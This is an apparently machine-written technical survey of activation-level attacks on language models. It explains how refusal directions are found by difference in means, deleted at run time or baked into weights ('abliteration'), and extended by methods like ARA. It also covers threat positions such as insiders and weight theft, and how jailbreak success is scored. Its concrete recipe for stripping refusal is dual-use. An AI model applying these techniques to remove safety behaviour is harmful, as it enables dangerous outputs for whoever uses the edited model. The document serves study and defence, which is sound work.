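# Activation-Level Attacks on Language Models and the Security of Model Internals

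## Model internals and who can reach them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant also train it to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons or fraud, and users have looked for ways around those refusals from the start. Most of their methods, known as jailbreaks, rely on the wording of the prompt. An activation-level attack changes the numbers that the model computes while it processes the prompt, and can leave the prompt itself unchanged. In published experiments, such changes have been enough to stop the model from refusing or to alter its behaviour in other ways.

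Anyone who runs an open-weight model can carry out an activation-level attack on it, because its weights are free to download. An ordinary customer of a chat service cannot, because the model runs on the provider's servers and customers reach it through an interface. The danger to a hosted model therefore depends on who besides the provider can access the computation.

### One token through a transformer

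Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of similar layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set the computation down in a few lines. The model first looks up the token at position $i$ in a table and gets back a vector, several thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model:

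$$x_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i)$$

This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector, one per token, that every layer reads from and adds to. Layer $l$ makes two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention term moves information between positions: it takes in the streams of all tokens up to $i$ and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The feed-forward term (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. After the last layer $L$, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

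$$y_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Unembed}(x_i^{(L+1)})\big)$$

The model picks a next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. (The formulas leave out position information and some rescaling steps.) Since layers only add to the stream, anything an attacker writes into it at layer 10 stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A model's weights are the numbers in its embedding table and its layers' matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, and they disappear when the run ends. For each token, attention computes a key and a value. When attention processes later tokens, it compares them with the key and adds in more of the value the closer the match. Serving software stores keys and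 values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A change to the weights therefore affects every later run of that copy of the model, while a change to the cache lasts as long as later tokens draw on it. Below, "internal state" means the activations and the cache together.

### Refusal training and directions

A model picks up harmful knowledge from the text it first learns from, and is trained to refuse later. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, followed by preference optimisation, which favours the answers that people or other models rated higher. The aim is a model that answers benign requests and declines harmful ones. The procedure doesn't require removing the harmful knowledge, and there is some evidence that it stays. *Is Abliteration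 Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a case study by Andrew Lee and colleagues in which preference optimisation left a model's capacity for toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. If that is the general pattern, an attacker only has to find the bypass, because the model already has the harmful knowledge.

An activation vector is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a unit vector $\hat{r}$ in that space, and the dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$ gives the component of an activation $x$ along it. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions, with the size of the component tracking how strongly a concept is present. Arditi and colleagues list earlier work that found directions for truth, sentiment, humour and topic. Being able to read a concept off a direction is only weak evidence for this view, since a concept can leave a trace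 that the model never uses. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which adding or removing the component changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. The architecture also makes the idea plausible, because layers write to the residual stream by addition and read from it largely through matrix multiplication, and a direction is about the simplest signal they could pass to one another this way.

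The commonest way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on a set $D_+$ of prompts that show the concept and a set $D_-$ that do not, averages the activations on each at the same layer and token position, and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{t \in D_+} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{t \in D_-} x(t), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

For refusal, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Features that the two sets share, such as grammar and chat formatting, roughly cancel, while all their differences remain. This is a weakness of the method, because harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in topic and danger as well as in whether the model is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, whose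 work Young also cites, found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. An attacker does not need to know what the direction represents, as long as it can be used to switch refusal off.

### Five positions from which to attack

Read access lets someone see a model's internal state, and write access lets them change it. Published attacks assume very different amounts of each.

| Position | Can read | Can write |
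|---|---|---|
| User who sends text only | The answer, sometimes token probabilities | The words of the prompt |
| User of a hosted interface that accepts vectors or steering | The answer, plus activations if the interface returns them | Input vectors or changes to activations, as far as the interface allows |
| Someone inside the serving system | Activations and cache, often the weights in memory | Activations and cache during a run |
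| Supplier of components | Nothing from the victim's runs | A vector or module, prepared in advance, that the victim loads |
| Holder of the weights | Everything | Everything, permanently if desired |

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering takes a model to internal states that a text-only user cannot reach. A steering vector, which is added to activations during a run to push behaviour one way, moves them to a point that no prompt produces, with probability one over the random draw of the model's initial weights. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each produces one activation vector at a given layer and position, so prompts reach only scattered points in a continuous space. The result covers vectors obtained by difference in means. Even a vector built to match some prompt's activations at one token loses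 the match at the next.

They conclude that a successful attack on internals does not show that a prompt could do the same. This is logically correct, but the theorem concerns exact equality of internal states, and a user who can only enter text can sometimes produce the same behaviour through a different state. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a string of text that, appended to harmful requests, strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. Developers can also make text-only attacks easier by accident. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model for harmless purposes raises the risk that such attacks will jailbreak it.

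Some hosted interfaces accept embedding vectors in place of text. The open-source serving program vLLM has this option, which its documentation advises operators to allow only for trusted users, and NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* documentation describes a similar one. A user with this access can attempt an embedding attack, which optimises the input vectors directly instead of searching for words. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives deeper access, letting researchers read and change activations inside large models on shared servers. Its models are open-weight, so an attacker gains little beyond the use of the hardware.

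The operator, an insider and an intruder have much the same technical powers inside a serving system, and differ mainly in whether they are authorised. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) assumes an attacker who can read and replace hidden states but cannot change the parameters, and describes this as a compromised or researcher-controlled pipeline, "not a remote user of a protected API". *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the necessary access is ordinary. Engineers routinely attach code to a running model to log its hidden states or measure its speed, and the same attachment points let someone overwrite a vector before it reaches the next layer.

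An intruder may also try to steal the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has broken into an inference server and reached the unencrypted weights, but who has no physical access and must smuggle them out through the model's responses. Success would give the intruder a copy of the weights. Even without a copy, the intruder could presumably still alter runs on the server while the break-in lasts.

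A supplier can attack a model without direct access to the victim's system by hiding the intervention in a component that the victim installs. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) describes a trade in ready-made steering vectors, which users download from public platforms such as Hugging Face and load as plugins. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into many features meant to be interpretable. Supplying the component gives the attacker indirect write access to the activations, but the attacker must choose the intervention before seeing any prompts.

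An attacker who has the weights can do all of the above and also retrain the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for stress-testing open-weight models, counts changes to either weights or internal representations as tampering and assumes the attacker has full access to both. It contrasts this with hosted fine-tuning services. Customers of those services also change weights, but through the provider, who can screen the training data and inspect the result. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer intervene, so any protection has to be in the model before release.

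### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers under attack. A person or a program has to judge what counts as an answer, and much of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in that judgment.

The scoring method that takes the least compute searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts any response without them as a success. Most recent work instead uses a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the response and classifies them. Arditi and colleagues reported a refusal score from phrase matching and a safety score from the judge Llama Guard 2, because phrase matching cannot measure whether a response is harmful or even coherent.

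To test how reliable such scorers are, Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 responses by hand as either fulfilling an unsafe request or refusing it, then compared automatic scorers with the human labels on 4,400 of those responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters here because about 70% of the labels were refusals, so a scorer that always answered "refusal" would agree with the humans about 70% of the time but get a kappa of zero.

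| Scorer | Kappa against human labels | Time per pass over 440 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | about 0 s |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 | 13 s |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 | 16 s |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 13 s |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.79 | 260 s |
| Fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | about 0.81 | 10–14 s |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they learned from 2,640 labels by the same annotators, on other responses to the same 440 requests. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier used somewhat different definitions of harm. The table is therefore a fair guide to how poor keyword matching is, but it is less reliable for estimating how much better a custom judge would do on someone else's data.

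The same tools score quite differently on other test sets. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), WildGuard agreed with one human annotator on 525 of 540 responses, or 97%, without correction for chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that WildGuard labelled many responses as compliance that humans had labelled as refusals. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found the same bias in a newer Llama Guard on a small sample of 97 responses, where kappa was 0.90 and all five errors overstated the attack's success.

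A jailbreak scorer can have fairly high accuracy and still overstate how many attacks succeed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on two human-labelled sets. One set contained 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and humans had judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of the 330 responses correctly, but its precision was only 64.7%, which implies that about 30 of the roughly 85 responses it labelled as successes were failures. The best scorer, JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and grades each one, mislabelled only 3.9% of the failed attempts as successes.

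It is still unclear how judges behave on models with altered internals. Judges are sensitive to the form of an output, and altered models can write strangely. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that modified outputs easily misled WildGuard. Young, who used WildGuard on dozens of models with refusal edited out, notes that nobody has validated it against human labels on such models. In Young's tests, keyword counts and WildGuard differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model, and without human labels it is impossible to tell which was more accurate.

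Scores are most distorted when the attack has damaged the model. Xie and colleagues count a nonsensical response as a refusal, which is reasonable because it helps nobody. One of their Mistral models fulfilled 67% of unsafe requests in plain English but none in a simple cipher, only because it could not read the cipher. Similarly, an activation edit that reduces a model to gibberish will look like a failed attack, and a defence that does so under attack will look like a success. A keyword scorer makes the opposite error, counting gibberish as harmful compliance because it contains no apology. Trained classifiers can also misjudge outputs. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the larger HarmBench classifier flagged 13% of garbled outputs and 28% of refusals as harmful.

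Careful researchers therefore check coherence separately, though it is hard to score. The human raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* agreed on it 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.24 because nearly every response was coherent, which made chance agreement high. Jenny and colleagues sort responses into refusals, unrelated or vague answers, and actionable ones, and count only the last as success. Their automatic judge kept labeling vague answers as actionable, so they made the final decision by hand. They also try 32 settings on each request and count the attack as successful if any of them works. Hossain and colleagues search 40 configurations for each attack and model and report the most harmful. Searching over settings is the right way to estimate a worst case, but it gives little information about how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

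Capability must be tested separately, usually with a standard benchmark run before and after the attack. Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with only if its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, their search found models that scored as very harmful but had lost much of their usefulness. Even an undamaged model may comply with more requests than it can carry out. In an experiment by Isaac David and Arthur Gervais that Young reviews, removing a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the model's score on the security tasks went from 0.46 to 0.50.

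## Removing refusal by deleting a direction

Removing a vector, as David and Gervais did, is called directional ablation. Arditi and colleagues introduced it as an attack on refusal in 2024. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, from five families and with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing. Others have since refined the technique, and some dispute what its success shows about how models represent refusal.

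### Choosing the vector

The method starts by computing the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Each combination of layer and token position gives a separate candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues used the positions of the few fixed formatting tokens between the user's instruction and a chat model's answer. A model with 32 layers and five such positions would have 160 candidates.

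To pick one, they tried every candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Deleting a good candidate should make the model answer harmful requests and should barely change its behaviour on harmless ones. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Full answers would have taken too long to generate, so they looked only at the first token. A given model tends to open its refusals in the same way, for instance with "I cannot", and the total probability $P$ of those opening tokens gives a quick score:

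$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The score is above zero when the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal. Of the candidate vectors that passed the other two tests, the researchers kept the one whose deletion lowered the score on harmful instructions the most. They excluded the last layers because a vector there might work simply by preventing the model from writing "I".

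The chosen vector is thus the best performer in a large set. Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof and say their method for extracting the direction is probably not the best one.

### Deleting and adding the direction

Directional ablation takes an activation $x$ and subtracts its component along the unit vector $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

If activations had three dimensions instead of several thousand, $x$ could be $(2, 1, 2)$ and $\hat{r}$ could be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Their dot product is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 2$, so $x$ contains two units of $\hat{r}$. Subtracting $2\hat{r} = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$ leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6, 2)$. The dot product of $x'$ with $\hat{r}$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so $x'$ has no component along $\hat{r}$. The subtraction leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ unchanged, including the third coordinate.

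Arditi and colleagues repeat the subtraction after every attention and feed-forward step, at every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the component back. Adding the direction requires a change at only one layer. They add the whole difference vector $r$, at its original length, and the residual stream carries it to later layers. If $r$ were $(3, 4, 0)$, five times as long as $\hat{r}$, then $x$ would become $(5, 5, 2)$ and its component along $\hat{r}$ would rise from 2 to 7. With this kind of addition, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

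On 100 harmful requests, deleting the direction cut the share of Llama-3 8B's answers that contained a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe from 97% to 15%. Fine-tuning the same model on harmful examples lowered both shares slightly more, to 0% and 8%, but required 243 harmful answers as training data, which deletion doesn't need.

Subtracting $r$ at one layer stops refusals about as well as deletion does, but it disturbs the model more. A harmful prompt has a large component along $\hat{r}$, and subtraction reduces it to roughly the level of a harmless prompt. A harmless prompt starts with a small component, and subtraction pushes it far below zero, outside the model's normal range. In the example above, subtracting $(3, 4, 0)$ would take the component from 2 to −3, while deletion would take it to 0. On text that Llama-3 8B had itself written,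 the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 with deletion and 0.441 with subtraction.

### Making the edit permanent

Deletion during a run requires write access to every run. Someone who holds the weights can get the same effect once and for all. Each attention or feed-forward step ends with a matrix $W$ that turns the step's internal result $t$ into an addition to the residual stream:

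$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + Wt$$

Deleting $\hat{r}$ from the result gives

$$x'_{\text{post}} = \big(x_{\text{pre}} - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x_{\text{pre}}\big) + \big(W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W\big)t$$

If all earlier steps have had the same treatment, $x_{\text{pre}}$ has no component along $\hat{r}$ and the first bracket is just $x_{\text{pre}}$. The run-time deletion then does exactly what a changed matrix would do:

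$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

Arditi and colleagues call this weight orthogonalisation. The edit removes the component along $\hat{r}$ from each column of $W$, as the worked example did for $x$. A column $(2, 1, 2)$ becomes $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$. The product $Wt$ is a weighted sum of these columns, so it has no component along $\hat{r}$ either. The stream must also have no such component from the start, so the same edit must cover the embedding table and any bias terms as well as the output matrices of every layer.

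The edited file runs like any other model. Users came to call this permanent form abliteration, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. They argue that it doesn't much change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. But it takes less effort than fine-tuning, because the attacker doesn't have to collect harmful answers or train anything.

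"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" compares the edit with other jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own classifier. The most successful of the other jailbreaks was GCG, which runs a new search for each request to find a string of text to append to it.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt | GCG, one search per request |
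|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

The system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation, greatly affected the attack's success rate on Llama-2 but had little effect on Qwen. Llama-2's default prompt tells it to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues first suspected that this wording explained the difference, so they gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models. The success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B. Across 12 system prompts, it averaged 30.0% on the edited Llama-2 7B, with a standard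 deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on the edited Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues think Llama-2 may follow system prompts more closely.

An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher Llama-2 figures are the relevant ones for open-weight models. The lower figures indicate that an edited Llama-2 can still refuse a request when instructed to, so it must have a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the deleted direction.

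### Is refusal one direction?

Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. This could mean only that deleting one well-chosen vector is enough to stop a model from refusing, or it could make the stronger claim that the model represents refusal along one line and nowhere else. Most of the dispute is about the stronger claim, though people often confuse the two.

The best-known challenge comes from Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work Young reviews. They searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, and found several that together span what they call a concept cone. The cone contains every non-negative combination of a few basis directions, and all of these vectors influence refusal. They also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent. Deleting one can change how strongly the model expresses another, because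 later layers compute from the edited activations. Giorgio Piras and colleagues instead grouped the activations of harmful prompts into clusters with a self-organising map, a small grid of prototypes fitted to the data, and took one direction per cluster. They report that deleting several of these directions worked better than deleting the single difference-in-means direction.

Neither result shows that an attacker needs several directions. Young points out that deleting more directions also removes more of what the model can represent. The same review also includes contrary evidence. Han Wang and colleagues found that one dimension is enough to steer refusals on safety grounds. Wenbo Pan and colleagues found that in Llama-3 8B one dominant direction governs refusal, while weaker perpendicular directions, such as one for role-play, adjust it.

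Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used the difference in means to compute a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained requests for help with crime or hate speech. Others asked for things the model cannot do, treated it as a human being or left out information it needed. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions clustered together, apart from the directions for prompts that left out information or asked for something the model cannot do.

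Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect. In Gemma, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, nearly every direction made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed in style. A direction taken from prompts that treat the model as a person produced refusals that stressed it was a machine, and one taken from incomplete requests produced curt expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all control the same thing, how often the model refuses. The main figures are weak evidence for this, because they come from strengths at which almost all responses are refusals, which leaves little room for refusal rates to differ between directions. But the researchers also tried weaker additions, and report that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together at those strengths too.

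To find out why such different vectors behave alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. A small core of features appeared in every kind of refusal, and many others appeared only with particular topics or styles. Each direction would then be a different mixture of features that includes the common core, which fits the results of adding the directions well.

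Deleting a direction gave less clear results. Joad and colleagues took harmful prompts that each model had refused before the edit and counted how many it answered afterward.

| Deleted direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Over-refusal of harmless prompts | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Requests for help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
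| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Directions from single sets transferred badly. Joad and colleagues also report that deleting the general safety direction made refusals collapse on the safety prompts and left 30% to 50% of refusals on the others. That is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen, where only 12.5% of the pooled prompts changed. The most informative row is the one for the mixture, which is still a single vector, because deleting it overcame most refusals in all three models. The paper's title is therefore right about how the models represent refusal, but its best attack deletes only one direction.

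How the attacker mixes the prompts matters as well. Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026), in *WRDO*, kept a separate direction $r_i$ for each harmful prompt, measured from the average harmless activation, and learned how much weight $w_i$ each should have:

$$r(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\big\lVert \sum_i w_i r_i \big\rVert}$$

They found the weights by trial and error, rewarding combinations that led to answers a judge model labelled unsafe. On Qwen3-8B, the ordinary difference in means had a success rate of 11% to 44%, depending on which of three judges scored the answers, and the learned mixture had 87% to 94%. Most of that advantage disappeared when they strengthened the edit to subtract more than the whole component, which reverses the component instead of deleting it. The ordinary direction then reached 80% to 91% and the learned mixture 93% to 96%. The ordinary direction was therefore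 fairly good, and much of its earlier weakness came from too weak an edit. These figures need some caution because the judges sometimes disagreed sharply. For an unweighted average of the per-prompt directions at the higher strength, WildGuard put the success rate at 0.2% and the other two judges put it at about 90%.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues looked for it in base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no chat or safety training. In the four they show, harmful prompts produced activations that point strongly along the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, and harmless prompts did not. Safety training thus seems to link refusal to something the model had already learned, possibly a representation of harm. Connor Kissane and colleagues, cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models also refuse a substantial share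 of requests, so the model may have learned some of its refusal behavior from its original training text too.

### Refusal in other languages

Deleting a refusal direction computed from prompts in one language also reduces refusal in others, which suggests that the direction does not just encode English phrases of apology. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts of Arditi and colleagues into 13 languages besides English and tested models on 572 harmful prompts per language. Deleting a direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance in all 14 languages. Deleting one computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or more across the other languages in which the models normally refuse.

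Yoruba was the exception. Before any edit, Llama-3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Gemma-2 9B complied with 56.6% in Yoruba, and deleting the English refusal direction raised that to 87%.

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel, which explains why a direction from one language works in another. They also found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. A harmful request in Yoruba may therefore fail to activate a working refusal mechanism. The prompts were machine translations of the same English originals, and WildGuard scored the answers after they were translated back into English. The shared subject matter could account for some of the similarity between the directions, but not for the change in behaviour, since deleting the vector stopped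 refusals in languages that were not used to derive it.

An attacker therefore needs only English prompts. The finding is also evidence against the idea that refusal consists of many separate habits, at least for harmful requests.

### Reasoning models

Whether an ordinary chat model refuses has to be settled by the time it writes its first word. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences, and whether it refuses could be settled at any point in that chain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models. Three were trained to reason by imitating the output of larger models. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained through reinforcement learning, including explicit training to reason about safety rules.

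They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less once the chain was fixed, so at least part of the decision happens during the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the chain left almost no variation.

The researchers then had the models continue from longer and longer pieces of a chain, on prompts where the outcome depended on the chain. In a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the first sentence often determined the outcome. The model's answers scored 0.98 out of 1 for compliance when the chain began by asking how someone might commit a certain crime, and 0.00 when it began by stating that someone was asking how to commit that crime. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

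Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought, and deleted them. Harmful compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in models that answer at once. Scores on benign reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. This damage may partly explain the attack's lower success, because the researchers scored any answer the edited model failed to finish as zero. That was sensible, since an unfinished answer is of little use to an attacker, but it means that a low compliance score doesn't always indicate a refusal.

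One explanation for the greater damage is that a long chain of reasoning gives the model many chances to return to a refusal, so the edit must act throughout and disrupts the reasoning. The experiments did not test this. The models were also small, and three of the four were distilled, so the result is weak evidence about the largest reasoning models.

### Do newer models resist?

Developers have known about the 2024 result for more than two years, and several research groups now train models to keep refusing after such edits. The developer of a newer method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), reports that deleting directions works easily on older models but increasingly fails on recent ones. ARA runs an optimiser on each matrix it edits, without looking for a direction. The optimiser moves the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts towards its outputs on harmless prompts, while keeping the latter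 unchanged. In principle, ARA can remove a refusal mechanism of any shape, provided that the mechanism passes through the edited matrices and is simple enough for the update to capture.

In November 2026 Young independently tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer models. Young edited every model with ARA and with three methods that delete directions (four in the smallest pair). Each method had the same search effort and the same limit on how much the edit could change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Young then used WildGuard to count the remaining refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. The table gives the change from the older model to the newer one in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

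| Older → newer model | Before any edit | After deleting directions (mean) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Only the OLMo pair clearly fits the developer's account. Its two models refused about equally often before editing. One refined version of directional ablation cut the older model's refusal rate to 3.6% but left the newer model's at 65.0%, while ARA reduced both to between 10% and 14%. In the small Qwen pair, and in the larger one after directional edits, the newer model still refused more often, but by about the same margin as before editing. In the Mistral pair, the newer model also refused more often before editing,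 but that difference disappeared afterward.

The Gemma increase after directional edits depends on the choice of prompts. It came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, where the change was +49.3 points, compared with −6.8 points on the four public collections. One edit of Gemma-4-31B, the plain difference in means, did not reduce refusals. The model refused 89.3% of the prompts before the edit and 90.1% after it. ARA reduced the same model's refusal rate to 0.6%, so researchers who tested only the plain difference in means would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

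Some of the apparent resistance is a side effect of the architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models multiply each coordinate of an attention or feed-forward step's output by its own learned factor before adding the output to the residual stream. This rescaling can restore part of the deleted direction. For example, an edited column $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$ has no component along $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, but multiplying its coordinates by 1, 2 and 1 gives $(0.8, -1.2, 2)$, whose component along $\hat{r}$ is $0.48 - 0.96 = -0.48$. Young corrected one of the methods for this, and refusals fell further in all four models, by 3.1 to 19.9 points. The newer OLMo model still kept 57.0 points more refusals than the older one under that method, so the rescaling doesn't explain the OLMo result. In a study of a small OLMo model, training on more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made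 single-vector deletion less effective. This could explain the result, but Young did not measure whether it had happened in the larger models.

The searches behind these numbers involve chance, and Young ran each search only once for the four larger pairs. On the small pair, a repeat with different random choices changed the remaining refusals in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2, and the ARA difference fell from +14.2 points to 0.0. If the larger models vary as much, only the OLMo increase after directional edits can be distinguished from chance under both statistical models Young tried. The paired models also differ in size, architecture and training recipe, so even a reliable difference couldn't be attributed to better safety training. Young switched off chains of thought in the tests, and no person checked WildGuard's labels. WildGuard and the OLMo models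 come from the same developer and share some training data, though a second judge found nearly the same OLMo increase, 32.3 points.

The remaining refusals do not show what a determined attacker could achieve. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, against 14.0% for the best of Young's own edits. A version of Olmo-3.1-32B, the model that had looked most resistant under a fixed budget, refused 0.7%, against 10.8%. Both versions stayed within a percentage point of the original models in general ability. Young's own searches were short, with a median of 18 minutes on one high-end processor for a directional edit and 81 minutes for ARA.

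### Side effects on ability and judgement

In early tests, deleting a direction from every layer did little damage to the models. Arditi and colleagues compared the original and edited versions of all 13 models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The average drop was under 1%, and most differences were too small to separate from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. No other model lost more than 1.6 points on that test.

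These results are less surprising because deleting a direction changes a run only to the extent that the activations contain it, and on most benchmark questions they contain hardly any. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that this holds even for dangerous subjects when the format is multiple choice. They used questions on biological, chemical and computer weapons that Llama-3.1 8B usually refused when they were open-ended. In that form, the questions produced activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to the refusal direction. With four options to choose from, the similarity fell to about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The model answered the multiple-choice versions, and deleting the direction left its choices essentially unchanged. A multiple-choice score can therefore show that an edited model has kept its knowledge,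 but almost nothing about how the edit affects open-ended answers. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, though much more weakly.

The edit does change answers to ordinary questions that activate the direction. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and many of its questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes or misinformation. All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited did worse on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. In one of their examples, a question asks why the government hides the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B challenged the premise. The edited version conceded that there was no definitive proof, but then offered reasons why a government might keep such a secret. The direction seems to help the model challenge false premises as well as refuse harmful requests.

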